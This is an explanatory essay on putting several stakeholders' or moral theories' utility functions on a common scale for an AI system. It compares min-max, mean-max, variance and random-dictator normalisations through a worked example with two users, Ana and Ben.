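# Putting several AI objectives on one scale by willingness to pay, and whether the reported valuations can be trusted

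## Why do several objectives need a common scale before a system can add them?

Utility normalisation puts the preferences of several parties on one scale so that a single decision-maker can add them. Welfare economists and utilitarian philosophers have long wanted such a scale because they work with totals across people, and people's preferences have no shared unit. AI researchers need one when they build a system that serves several people or pursues several goals at once. One family of scales uses willingness to pay, the most a party would give up, in utility or money, to move from one stated outcome to another. The parties usually report their own valuations, so anyone who relies on such a scale also has to ask whether the parties are reporting honestly.

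Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, share an AI assistant that must adopt one of four policies. Ana and Ben are its stakeholders, the people whose objectives it has to weigh. Policy D is the status quo, also called the default point, which applies if they reach no agreement.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Sum | Sum with Ben's numbers tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 12 | 32 |
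| C | 7 | 6 | 13 | 25 |
| D (status quo) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

As the numbers stand, C wins with 13. Multiplying all of Ben's numbers by 3 makes B win with 32, even though the tripled numbers describe exactly the same preferences as the original ones.

### Where the numbers come from

A utility function is a set of numbers that represents one party's preferences over outcomes and over gambles between outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, build one from choices between gambles, and their method works on Ana's column. Her favourite policy, A, gets 10 and her least favourite, D, gets 0. C's number depends on which gamble between A and D she likes exactly as much as getting C for certain. If that gamble is a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of D, C gets 7. B gets 2, because she likes it exactly as much as a 20% chance of A and an 80% chance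 of D. Ben's favourite is B, at 10, and his least favourite is A, at 0. He likes C and D each exactly as much as a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of A, so both get 6.

The method works for anyone whose preferences obey the four axioms of expected utility theory, often called the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The person can compare any two gambles; the comparisons form a consistent order; mixing the same third gamble into both sides of a comparison does not reverse it; and no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. If these axioms hold, a gamble's utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

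The endpoints 0 and 10 are arbitrary. Adding 100 to each of Ben's numbers raises the value of every gamble by 100, and tripling them triples every gamble's value, so neither change affects which gambles he prefers. In general, if U represents someone's preferences, so does aU + b for any positive a and any b (a positive affine transformation of U). These transformations preserve ratios between differences. Ben's step from C up to B is two thirds as large as his step from A up to C, whether the steps are written as 4 and 6 or as 12 and 18.

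MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that two people's utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference in utility between coffee and tea for one person is twice the difference between beer and vodka for the other.

Adding the constant b to Ben's column doesn't change which policy wins. If b is 100, all four totals rise by 100 and C still wins. Multiplying his column can change the winner. If the multiplier is k, the totals become 10 for A, 2 + 10k for B, 7 + 6k for C and 6k for D. Policy A wins when k is below 0.5, C wins between 0.5 and 1.25, and B wins above 1.25. D never wins, because Ana prefers C to D and Ben is indifferent between them. The assistant can therefore rule out D from preferences alone, but its choice among the other three depends on k, which neither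 Ana's preferences nor Ben's determine. Watching them for longer would not reveal k. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) note in *Policy Aggregation* that an observer may recover a reward function that fits a person's behaviour, but can't tell it apart from rescaled copies.

### Could the system avoid magnitudes altogether?

Alamdari and colleagues recommend roughly this approach. They study AI systems whose users have different reward functions, and they use voting methods to get rules whose results don't depend on anyone's multiplier. One such method is the Borda count, in which each voter gives a policy one point for every policy they rank below it. Ana gives 3 points to A, 2 to C and 1 to B. Ben gives 3 to B, and 1 each to C and D, which he ranks above only A. B wins with 4 points, against 3 each for A and C. Tripling Ben's original numbers wouldn't change the result, because his ranking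 would stay the same.

Rankings omit how much each person cares. Ana's drop from C to B covers half the distance between her best and worst policies, and her drop from B to D covers a fifth of it, but the Borda count treats both as one place in a ranking. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives a more extreme example from the economist David Pearce. Four of five kindergarten children prefer option x to option y, because x brings each of them 1,001 toys and y only 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness, which y would cure. Counting the rankings selects x, though nobody who knew the stakes would choose it. Voting may still be the better choice where the numbers are unreliable, but a system that takes stakes into account has to compare their sizes across people, which requires a common unit.

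### What Harsanyi proved and what he left open

The usual argument for adding utilities, as opposed to multiplying them or looking only at the worst-off party, comes from the economist John Harsanyi. His aggregation theorem dates from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three conditions. Each individual's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. The overall ranking, the one the group or the AI system acts on, obeys them too. And if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is better for someone (the strong Pareto condition). It follows that the overall ranking has the form

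W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where each U is one party's utility function and each w is a positive weight.

In their proof, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk divide fruit between two people who both like bananas best and coconuts least. One is about to get an apple, worth *a* to her on a scale where a coconut is 0 and a banana is 1. The other is about to get a strawberry, worth *s* to him on his own scale with the same endpoints. On the overall scale, two coconuts are worth 0, two bananas are worth 1, and *x* is the unknown value of her apple and his strawberry together.

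In one coin flip, heads gives both people their fruit and tails gives both a coconut. In another, heads gives her the apple and him a coconut, and tails gives him the strawberry and her a coconut. Each person has the same even chance of their fruit in both flips, so by the Pareto condition the flips are equally good. The first is worth half of *x*. In the second, the apple is as good for her as a chance *a* of a banana, and he gets a coconut whether or not she gets the banana. An apple for her alone is therefore worth *a* times *w*, where *w* is the overall value of a banana for her and a coconut for him. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for him alone is worth *s* times *v*, where *v* is the overall value of a banana for him and a coconut for her. The second flip is then worth half of *aw* + *sv*. Since the two flips are equally good, *x* = *aw* + *sv*, which is a weighted sum of *a* and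 *s*.

Each of the weights *w* and *v* is the overall value of pleasing one person fully and the other not at all. The argument depends on these weights existing but includes no method for finding them.

One can write Harsanyi's result without weights by choosing each person's unit to include the weight, and this has caused some confusion. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, since utilities derived from each person's separate preferences carry no standard of comparison between persons. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about equal weights, which no version of the theorem can guarantee unless the scale of the utilities already means something. For Ana and Ben, "equal weights" picks C with the original numbers and B with the tripled ones. Peitler and Schlag start from Harsanyi's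 sum and add axioms to determine the weights. In general, anyone who wants definite weights has to add a principle that Harsanyi did not use.

Two of Harsanyi's assumptions are also somewhat doubtful in the AI case. The first is that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the theorem can fail when they do not. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers an AI system that serves two people with different beliefs. Each would give up priority in futures she thinks unlikely to gain priority in futures she expects, so an efficient policy shifts weight over time towards whoever predicted the system's observations better. The second assumption is that the overall ranking should obey the expected utility axioms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that alignment researchers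 commonly rely on Harsanyi to justify a weighted aggregate, and argues that non-utilitarian rules may often be better in practice even for those who accept his ideal.

### Where the problem turns up in AI

The need for a common scale can arise with a single agent that is unsure what to value. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong considers a person unsure whether to accept average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average utility, or total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. Total utilitarianism produces larger numbers when populations are large, so it tends to determine the result of a naive expected-value calculation even when the person thinks it very unlikely to be right. If the person also considers an "exponential" theory, which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population, that theory determines the result for a choice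 that creates ten thousand people, even if the person gives it almost no credence.

Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) put this in a formula in *Loudness*, a technical note from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An AI system that maximises expected utility under uncertainty about its own preferences weighs each candidate utility function by its probability times its scale, a product they call loudness. Scale here means the distance between the function's lowest and highest values. Suppose the assistant gives Ana's and Ben's values a 50% chance each of being the right ones. Tripling Ben's numbers then has the same effect on its choices as raising the probability of his values to 75%. The case of two real people differs in that Ana and Ben may simply want different things, whereas an uncertain agent can sometimes learn which values are right.

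When several people share one system, the choice of unit can go unnoticed in a technical step. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder by a list of weights on the features of an outcome, rescales each list so that the squares of its weights sum to 1, and averages the lists. It mentions that the weights themselves could be made to sum to 1 instead. The choice affects how much each stakeholder counts. Suppose one stakeholder cares about a single feature and another cares equally about two. The first has a weight of 1 under either convention. The second has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 if the weights sum to 1, but about 0.71 and 0.71 if their squares do, and so counts about 41% more relative to the first. Developers who train a model on several rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, face the same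 choice when they combine the rewards into one number.

### Scaling each objective alone or all of them together

A normalisation is a rule that fixes the unit of each utility function so that a system can add them. Armstrong distinguishes two approaches. One, individual normalisation, sets each party's unit using only that party's own utility function and the available options. For example, it might set the gap between each person's best and worst policy to 1. Ana and Ben both have a gap of 10, so the rule divides both columns by 10 and C wins. Tripling Ben's column raises his gap to 30, but the rule then divides his column by 30, so C still wins.

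A collective normalisation may depend on all the utility functions and on how much credence or importance each one has. Armstrong's examples include the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over the default point, so the implied weight on Ana's utility depends on what Ben stands to gain. If a third person joins, the ratio between Ana's multiplier and Ben's stays the same under an individual rule but may change under a collective one. Both approaches still end in a weighted sum because, ties aside, any outcome where no party can gain without another losing maximises some weighted sum.

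Much of the early work on individual normalisation came from people in and around Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, including Armstrong, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who worked on it together. Armstrong calls the project a partial failure because no scale was better than the others in every respect, though the group learned a good deal about how the scales differ. MacAskill and colleagues later published a fuller treatment that covers both moral theories and people.

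### Reports and mechanisms

So far the assistant has had Ana's and Ben's true valuations, but in practice it has only their reports. A report is the valuation a party states, which may differ from its true valuation. A mechanism is a rule that turns reports into a decision and, in some cases, payments. The operator is whoever runs the mechanism, such as the assistant's developer.

One mechanism adds the reported values and adopts the policy with the highest total. If Ana and Ben report honestly, it adopts C, which is worth 6 to Ben. If Ben triples his numbers and Ana stays honest, it adopts B, which is truly worth 10 to him. A mechanism is strategyproof if no party can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. This one is not, because Ben gains by exaggerating. Dividing each person's reports by the gap between their highest and lowest values cancels the tripling. Ben can still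 misstate how much the policies are worth to him relative to one another, for instance by claiming that C is worth much less than it is. An assistant that always adopts the policy Ana reports as her favourite is strategyproof, since neither she nor Ben can gain by lying, but it ignores Ben's objective.

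## How does willingness to pay give a scale?

Suppose for now that Ana and Ben report honestly. The assistant still needs a unit for each of them, and one way to get it is to ask how much each would give up to replace one outcome with another. Stuart Armstrong observed in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019) that most of the known normalisations have this form. Each party faces an outcome it likes less and may pay, in utility, to switch to one it likes more. The most it would pay is the difference between the two outcomes on its own utility function, because at that price it is exactly as well off switching as staying. The system then divides the party's whole utility function by the price:

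û = u / (u(better outcome) − u(worse outcome))

After the division, the switch is worth 1 to every party. Ana's and Ben's preferences don't determine which switch to use, so whoever designs the assistant has to judge which one should count equally for both of them.

### What can it mean to pay in utility?

A reader of Armstrong's post asked what "paying utility" means. The phrase is puzzling because a party that maximises its utility would never pay anything that lowers its total. Another reader replied that the party pays outside the decision at hand, by accepting something it dislikes elsewhere in exchange for influence over the decision. It does this only if the exchange doesn't leave it worse off overall. How much it accepts then shows how important the decision is compared with everything else it cares about.

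Suppose Ana could move the assistant from D to A by taking on extra household chores, and 20 hours a month is the most she would accept. If every hour is equally unpleasant, she should accept up to 14 hours to move from D to C, because she values that step 70% as much. If the hours get more unpleasant as they add up, she might accept 17, and hours would no longer be proportional to utility. According to the same reply, people also often state such prices in money and assume, usually without mentioning it, that utility is roughly linear over the amounts involved. The two domains also have to be separate. If the assistant did all the housework under policy A, Ana couldn't offer to do extra chores in exchange for A.

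Nobody gets extra weight for being willing to pay more, because the system divides each person's valuations by the most they would pay to move from their worst policy to their best. Suppose Ana would do at most 20 hours of chores for that move and Ben at most 2. Both amounts become 1. If the assistant added up the hours directly, A would win with 20, against 15.2 for C and 6 for B. The main solution in *Rational Bargaining* (2026) sets each party's disagreement outcome to 0 and best alternative to 1 before adding. The paper also has a version without normalisation, for cases where utilities have an absolute meaning, such as when they measure what each person would pay to bring about an alternative. Adding hours makes sense only if an hour means the same for both people, and Ben may have less free time than Ana.

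### Four switches and their prices

In min-max normalisation, each party imagines that an opponent controls the decision. The opponent wants the exact reverse of what the party wants (it maximises −u), so it would pick the party's worst policy. The party pays to take control and pick its best one:

price = max u − min u

Ana would pick A and her opponent would pick D. Ben would pick B and his opponent would pick A. Ana and Ben would each pay 10, so the totals are 1.0 for A, 1.2 for B, 1.3 for C and 0.6 for D. Peitler and Schlag call adding utilities on this scale relative utilitarianism, as economists do. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the same rule in 2000 for comparing moral theories. Armstrong has said he doesn't see why the worst case should matter, and suspects that a scale based on it encourages extortion.

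Mean-max normalisation replaces the opponent with chance. The party faces a policy picked at random and pays to choose for itself:

price = max u − mean u

The mean over the available policies is 4.75 for Ana and 5.5 for Ben, so Ana would pay 5.25 and Ben 4.5. Armstrong also interprets this price as what an agent that knew nothing about its own utility function would pay to learn it, since without that knowledge it could do no better than choose at random.

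In min-mean normalisation, the party pays to move the decision from the opponent to chance:

price = mean u − min u

Ana would pay 4.75 and Ben 5.5. Switching from the opponent to chance and then from chance to one's own control makes up the whole min-max switch, so the two prices always add up to the min-max price (4.75 + 5.25 = 10 for Ana). Both scales entered the literature as objections to min-max, as MacAskill and colleagues recount. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that one could just as fairly set a person's worst alternative to 0 and the sum over all alternatives to 1, which amounts to min-mean when everyone has the same number of options. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli later asked why Lockhart equalised the maximum and minimum rather than, say, the mean and maximum.

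The mean difference method uses two random draws. The party would get the worse of the two policies and pays to get the better one. Its price is the average over all possible draws:

price = Σⱼ Σₖ qⱼ qₖ |u(πⱼ) − u(πₖ)|

Here πⱼ and πₖ are policies, and each q is the probability of drawing the corresponding policy. For Ana, the six pairs of policies differ by 8, 3, 10, 5, 2 and 7, which add up to 35. Ben's differences add up to 30. Drawing twice from four equally likely policies has 16 possible outcomes. Each pair comes up in two of them, and in the other four the same policy is drawn twice, so the price is zero. The average price is therefore 70/16, or 4.375, for Ana and 60/16, or 3.75, for Ben.

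| Scale | Switch | Ana's price | Ben's price | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | Opponent's control to own control | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 0.60 |
| Mean-max | Random policy to own control | 5.25 | 4.5 | 1.90 | 2.60 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Min-mean | Opponent's control to random policy | 4.75 | 5.5 | 2.11 | 2.24 | 2.56 | 1.09 |
| Mean difference | Worse to better of two random policies | 4.375 | 3.75 | 2.29 | 3.12 | 3.20 | 1.60 |

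Each row has its own unit, so scores can only be compared within a row. C wins in every row, but under mean-max it beats B by only 2.67 to 2.60. Ben gets at least 6 from three of the four policies, so a random policy already suits him fairly well and he would pay less than Ana to take control. His points are divided by this smaller price, so each one counts for more. Mean-max multiplies his original numbers by 5.25/4.5, or about 1.17, relative to Ana's, and B would win if this multiplier passed 1.25. The mean difference method happens to give the same multiplier here, while min-max gives 1 and min-mean gives about 0.86.

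Armstrong fits mutual-worth scaling into the same framework: there the party pays to move from the default point to full control of all decisions.

All the prices depend on which outcomes count as available. In Pearce's kindergarten example, x gives four healthy children one extra toy each and y cures the fifth child. If x and y are the only outcomes, min-max gives each healthy child a full point for the extra toy, and x wins by 4 to 1. Peitler and Schlag add possible outcomes that are not on the current menu, in which one of the healthy children dies. If the extra toy is now worth a thousandth of the difference between a healthy child's worst and best outcomes, y scores almost 5 and x still scores 4. They derive both versions from axioms, scaling either over the current menu or over everything possible in the setting.

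### Why variance and the Nash solution do not fit

Armstrong could not find a switch that matches methods that depend on the square of a utility, such as variance normalisation. The variance of a party's utility is its average squared distance from the mean, which equals half the average squared difference in utility between two randomly drawn policies. So it uses the same draws as the mean difference but squares each gap before averaging. People who maximise expected utility don't square gaps when they decide what to pay. Ana would pay 1 for either a certain gain of 1 or a 10% chance of gaining 10, although the average squared gain is 1 for the first and 10 for the second.

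The Nash bargaining solution doesn't fit because it needs no unit in the first place. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply it to moral theories in which a person has some credence, and choose the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

where each d is what a theory gets if there is no agreement and each p is the person's credence in it. If someone triples all of one theory's numbers, every product grows by the same factor and the same option wins. There is nothing left for a price to fix.

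Multiplying gains can also rank a coin flip above both of its possible outcomes, which the axioms of expected utility theory rule out. Suppose one option gives Ana a gain of 10 and Ben nothing, and another does the reverse. Both products are 0. A fair coin flip between the two gives each person an expected gain of 5, so with both exponents equal to 1 its product is 25. This is one way to see why, as Peitler and Schlag point out, the Nash outcome can't be read as the top choice of a social preference that obeys those axioms. They raise the same objection to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which uses the mutual-worth unit but doesn't add the gains. It picks the outcome that gives every party the same share of its maximum gain and makes that share as large as possible.

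### What is a random policy?

Armstrong liked mean-max for a long time because, as he explains in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, it seemed to give each utility function an equal chance of moving the outcome away from a random policy and towards the outcome it ranks highest. But "a random policy" has no settled meaning. If an AI system produces outputs at random, it will hit on an option with a short command more often than one with a long command, and most of its outputs may do nothing. If it chooses at random among outcomes, the length of the command doesn't matter.

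Later choices cause a similar problem. Suppose one option leads to twenty further choices and another leads to none. The option with no further choices has a 1 in 21 chance if all 21 endings are equally likely, but a 1 in 2 chance if the system first chooses between the two options with equal probability. With infinitely many policies, there may be no way to give each the same probability.

Adding a copy of a policy can change which policy wins. Suppose someone adds policy B′, which differs from B only in the colour of a button, so Ana and Ben each value it exactly as they value B. Ana's average falls to 4.2 and Ben's rises to 6.4. Ana would now pay 5.8 to take control, and Ben would pay 3.6. B then scores 3.12 and C scores 2.87, so the assistant adopts B or its copy, although nobody's preferences have changed.

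Armstrong's more basic objection is that a random policy includes options none of the parties would consider sensible. In the example, if the menu also listed a hundred policies worth 0 to both Ana and Ben, their averages would fall to about 0.2 and both prices would rise to about 9.8. The mean-max scale would then be almost the same as min-max, because a random policy would be nearly as bad for each of them as an opponent's choice.

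One response is to state the probabilities explicitly. MacAskill and colleagues accept that methods like these need a measure over all possible options, which sets how much each option counts in the average. They propose basing it on the decision-maker's beliefs, before she had any evidence, about which options would come up. If it used her current beliefs, the scale would shift every time she learned something. Two people may have different starting beliefs, so a system that serves both still needs one agreed set. MacAskill and colleagues reply that adding up people's preferences is already a problem when the people disagree about probabilities. That seems right, but the assistant's designer still has to justify the choice of starting beliefs, and the example with B′ suggests that this choice can decide the outcome.

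A uniform draw has an advantage if people want a disagreement outcome that reveals nothing about anyone's preferences, according to *Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining* (2021). The paper studies what a participant can be sure of getting whatever the others prefer, and an equal chance of every outcome is one of the guarantees it considers. According to the paper, letting a randomly chosen participant decide makes more sense when a group is dividing its time between different activities.

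### Drawing a dictator instead of a policy

Armstrong's replacement for the random policy is the random dictator. The system draws one party at random and follows that party's best policy. If πᵢ* is the best policy for party i and there are n parties, the random dictator policy is

π_rd = (1/n)π₁* + (1/n)π₂* + … + (1/n)πₙ*

and each party's price is what it would pay to be certain of control instead of entering the draw:

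price for party i = uᵢ(πᵢ*) − uᵢ(π_rd)

Ana's best policy is A and Ben's is B. The draw gives Ana an even chance of 10 or 2, which is worth 6, so she would pay 4 to get A instead. It gives Ben an even chance of 0 or 10, which is worth 5, so he would pay 5 to get B. After dividing each person's values by what they would pay, A and B both score 2.5, C scores 2.95 and D scores 1.2, so C wins again. Adding B′ or a hundred worthless policies changes none of this, because Ben's pick is worth 2 to Ana whichever copy he chooses, and nobody would pick a worthless policy.

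The draw would never select C, which is nobody's favourite. A reader of the post raised this as a known weakness of random dictators, which can give no chance to an option that everyone ranks second. Armstrong answered that the draw only sets the units, and the system still maximises the sum. Suppose five parties each value their own favourite at 1, a shared compromise at 0.5 and everything else at 0. Each has a 1 in 5 chance of winning the draw, so each would pay 0.8 to be certain of getting its favourite. Dividing every party's values by 0.8 gives each favourite a total score of 1.25 and the compromise a total of about 3.1.

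Ties are a problem for this method because, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, the random dictator's outcome is not well defined when a party has several equally good favourites (unless the other parties are indifferent between them too). Suppose Ben liked a new policy E exactly as much as B, and Ana valued E at 9. Ana would pay 4 for certain control if Ben's pick were B, but only 0.5 if it were E, and each of her points would then count eight times as much.

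A party's price can also be zero, which means it has nothing to gain from control because every other party's favourite policy is already among its own favourites. The formula would then divide by zero, so Armstrong chooses only among the policies that are best for that party and lets the other parties' utilities decide between them. The others lose little, since each of their favourites is still available.

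Stating a price before knowing how much is at stake also causes a problem. One commenter asked what happens if the system fixes its scale while unsure how large the universe is, and then finds out. Total utilitarianism has far more at stake in a large universe than in a small one, so a price based on the average of the two cases would give the theory almost all the influence if the universe turned out to be large and almost none if it was small. Armstrong suggested computing a separate price for each possible size. He acknowledged that dividing by each of these prices doesn't give the same result as dividing once by the average, and that his method gives total utilitarianism less weight in large universes.

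### Counting the same advantage twice

Armstrong himself worries that with the random dictator "the rich get richer". The method extends to parties with unequal weights by giving each a chance in the draw equal to its weight pᵢ, then maximising the sum of each pᵢ times that party's scaled utility. A party with a large weight will probably win the draw, so it would pay little to be certain of winning. The method divides its utility by that small price, which raises its influence, and then multiplies the result by the large weight, which raises its influence further.

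With two parties one can work out the size of the effect. Let g₁ be what the first party loses if it gets the second party's favourite instead of its own, and g₂ the same for the second party. The first party loses g₁ with probability p₂, so its price is p₂g₁. Its utility therefore gets a total multiplier of p₁/(p₂g₁), and the second party's gets p₂/(p₁g₂). The ratio between them is

(p₁/p₂)² × (g₂/g₁)

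so the method squares the ratio of the weights. Armstrong's example has weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The designer would presumably expect the first party to count 9 times as much, and it counts 81 times as much if the two losses are equal.

Smaller differences in weight can also change which option wins. Suppose the designer gives Ana a weight of 0.6 and Ben 0.4. If the prices stayed at 4 and 5, as in the even draw, the weights would enter only once and C would beat A by 1.53 to 1.50. But under the random dictator method the weights also change the draw, so Ana's price falls to 3.2, Ben's rises to 6, and A beats C by 1.88 to 1.71.

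The same thing can happen when all the weights are equal but some parties agree with each other. Armstrong considers ten parties, nine of which want roughly the same thing. If the nine agree exactly, each of them has a 90% chance of getting its favourite policy, and the tenth has a 10% chance. If every party would lose equally under the other side's policy, the tenth would pay nine times as much for certain control, so each of the nine gets a multiplier nine times as large as the tenth's. Together the nine count 81 times as much as the tenth, rather than the 9 times that counting heads would give. A random dictator scale is a collective normalisation, so a system that uses it has to fix the group's membership before setting anyone's unit.

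Armstrong mentions using the square root of each weight instead. For two parties, using the square roots in both the draw and the final sum would cancel the squaring exactly. But two parties with identical aims and weights of 0.2 each would then count for more in the sum than one party with those aims and a weight of 0.4. He says the obvious fixes all produce jumps, either when a party's weight approaches zero or when two utility functions become alike. He also says he isn't sure how serious the double counting is.

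## Which scale gives each objective an equal say?

The random dictator scale can count an advantage twice because it sets each party's unit by looking at all the parties together. Scales that look at one party at a time avoid this, but they disagree about how much Ben's points should count relative to Ana's, so a designer needs a reason to prefer one of them. One way to find a reason is to list the properties a fair scale should have and check which scales have them. Armstrong did this for five scales in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*:

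| Scale | Same unit for an objective and its opposite | Unaffected by duplicate options | Unaffected by irrelevant differences between worlds | Unaffected by unchosen options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean-max | No | No | Yes | No |
| Min-mean | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mean difference | Yes | No | No | No |
| Variance | Yes | No | No | No |

Variance scaling divides each party's numbers by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Armstrong thought min-max was the crudest of the five methods, and its good results surprised him.

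### What the first three properties involve

Suppose a third person, Carl, wants the exact opposite of what Ana wants. He values A at 0, B at 8, C at 3 and D at 10. If the assistant served only Ana and Carl, their preferences should cancel out. Under min-max they do, because both prices are 10 and all four policies tie. Under mean-max, Ana's price is 5.25 and Carl's is 4.75, so his points count about 11% more than hers and his favourite, D, wins.

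MacAskill and colleagues reject mean-max and min-mean because each favors one kind of moral theory over its opposite. Mean-max gives a lot of influence to a theory on which most options are nearly as good as possible and a few are terrible, and little to one on which most options are poor and a few are superb. Min-mean has the opposite bias.

Copying B changed the winner under mean-max, and so does copying A. Suppose the menu lists A four times, perhaps because any of four suppliers could carry it out and neither Ana nor Ben cares which. The menu now has seven entries. Ana's average rises from 4.75 to 7 and Ben's falls from 5.5 to about 3.14, so her mean-max price drops to 3 and his rises to about 6.86. The two leading scores are

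A: 10/3 + 0/6.86 = 3.33

C: 7/3 + 6/6.86 = 3.21

and A wins, although C won when the menu listed A once. Min-mean moves the other way. It divides Ana's numbers by 7 and Ben's by 3.14, which makes B the winner by 3.47 to 2.91. The copies also shift the variance and mean difference scales, but both still choose C. Under min-max nothing changes, because each person's best and worst policies are the same as before.

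The third property concerns facts that nobody cares about. Suppose the assistant will face one of two questions, each with a 50% chance. Only Ana cares about the first, and only Ben cares about the second. The right answer is worth 10 to the person who cares, and the wrong answer is worth 0. A policy specifies an answer to each question, so its expected value to each person is either 5 or 0. Every scale therefore treats Ana and Ben alike.

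Suppose that Ana's question is equally likely to arrive in blue or black ink, and that a plan can give a different answer for each colour. Her best plan is still worth 5, her worst 0 and the average 2.5, so min-max, mean-max and min-mean stay the same. But half of the plans now answer her question correctly in only one colour and are worth 2.5 to her. This makes her values less spread out, reducing their standard deviation from 2.5 to about 1.77. Her points then count about 41% more than Ben's under variance scaling and a third more under the mean difference method.

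Armstrong considers this a serious problem because a designer who used either scale could never ignore irrelevant facts. The problem arises because he draws whole plans at random. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to average the variance over the separate decisions a party might face, weighted by how likely each decision is. Splitting Ana's question into a blue version and a black version leaves that average unchanged, because each version has the same variance as the original question and half its probability. So the third "No" for variance applies to Armstrong's version and probably not to theirs.

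### Why every scale depends on unchosen options

The fourth property comes from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published around 1950. It shows that no rule can turn everyone's preferences into one consistent ranking if it also respects unanimous preferences, gives nobody dictatorial power and ignores preferences about options outside the menu. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) starts from the point that any comparison of strengths of preference must break the last condition. To say that Ana prefers C to B more strongly than Ben prefers B to C, one has to compare B and C with other options too.

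Dhillon and Mertens therefore weaken Arrow's conditions, mainly by dropping the requirement that the group's ranking ignore how strong people's preferences are. They prove that only the min-max sum satisfies the weaker conditions. This rule rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them.

Peitler and Schlag reach the same sum from axioms that are easier to interpret. They call an option comparable to a set of others if each person can find a gamble among those others that is exactly as good for them. When they scale over the current menu, deleting a comparable option must not change how the remaining options rank. C is comparable to A, B and D, so deleting it does not change how those three rank. D is not comparable to the rest, because it is Ana's worst policy and no gamble among A, B and C is as bad for her. Deleting D shrinks her range from 10 to 8, so her points count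 25% more.

Peitler and Schlag think some dependence on the menu is reasonable, and cite an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket, but would take it if there were a second one. The second apple affects the guest's choice even though the guest doesn't take it.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add a single axiom to Harsanyi's. If two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two options and everyone else is indifferent, the group should be indifferent. They measure strength as willingness to pay in probability. Suppose Ana would give up 50 percentage points of her chance of getting her favourite policy rather than her least favourite to have C instead of B, and Ben would give up 40 points of his to have B instead of C. Ana's preference is stronger, so C ranks above B.

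Karni and Weymark accept that comparing these percentages across people is a moral judgement. The comparison treats everyone as if they had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. Someone who believes that Ben has much more at stake than Ana in the whole decision would reject the axiom.

These results assume that people agree about probabilities. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, extends the approach to people who disagree, by averaging their beliefs and adding their 0-to-1 utilities. According to Peitler and Schlag, Brandl's rule is one of several that give up part of the Pareto condition to allow for such disagreement.

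In *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad* (2000), the economist Uzi Segal studied a group that divides a stock of goods among its members. His key axiom is that giving the whole stock to one person is equally bad whoever receives it. Suppose person i gets utility Mᵢ from the whole stock and anyone who receives nothing gets 0. If i receives everything, the weighted sum of utilities is wᵢMᵢ. The axiom requires this sum to be the same for every i, so each weight wᵢ must be proportional to 1/Mᵢ. This is min-max scaling with "nothing" as everyone's worst outcome.

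The idea applies only loosely to Ana and Ben, because Ben's favourite policy still gives Ana something. If the group regards A and B as equally bad dictatorships, then 10 = 2 + 10k, so Ben's multiplier k is 0.8. C wins with a total of 11.8, against 10 for each dictatorship. The random dictator scale with an even draw gives the same multiplier, since its prices for Ana and Ben are 4 and 5.

### The case for variance

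The axioms show what someone who uses min-max has to accept, but they don't answer Sen and Sepielli's objection that choosing min-max is arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues reply to this objection in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They judge the scales by the principle of equal say, which holds that parties with equal weight should have equal influence over decisions.

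Min-max does badly by this standard when some parties divide options into two groups and others see many small differences. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. In her form of utilitarianism, nothing is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Min-max makes lying as bad for the absolutist theory as going from the best outcome to the worst is for utilitarianism. If a happy life counts as 1 and a life of agony as −1, saving a family of four is worth only 4 points on a range of 20 billion. Under min-max, Sophie should therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%.

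Variance scaling reduces this effect because it also depends on the options between the extremes. Most of the choices Sophie might face make little difference to the utilitarian total, so the utilitarian theory's standard deviation is small compared with its range, and each life counts for more after scaling. Under the absolutist theory, options fall at one of two extremes, so the standard deviation is large compared with the range.

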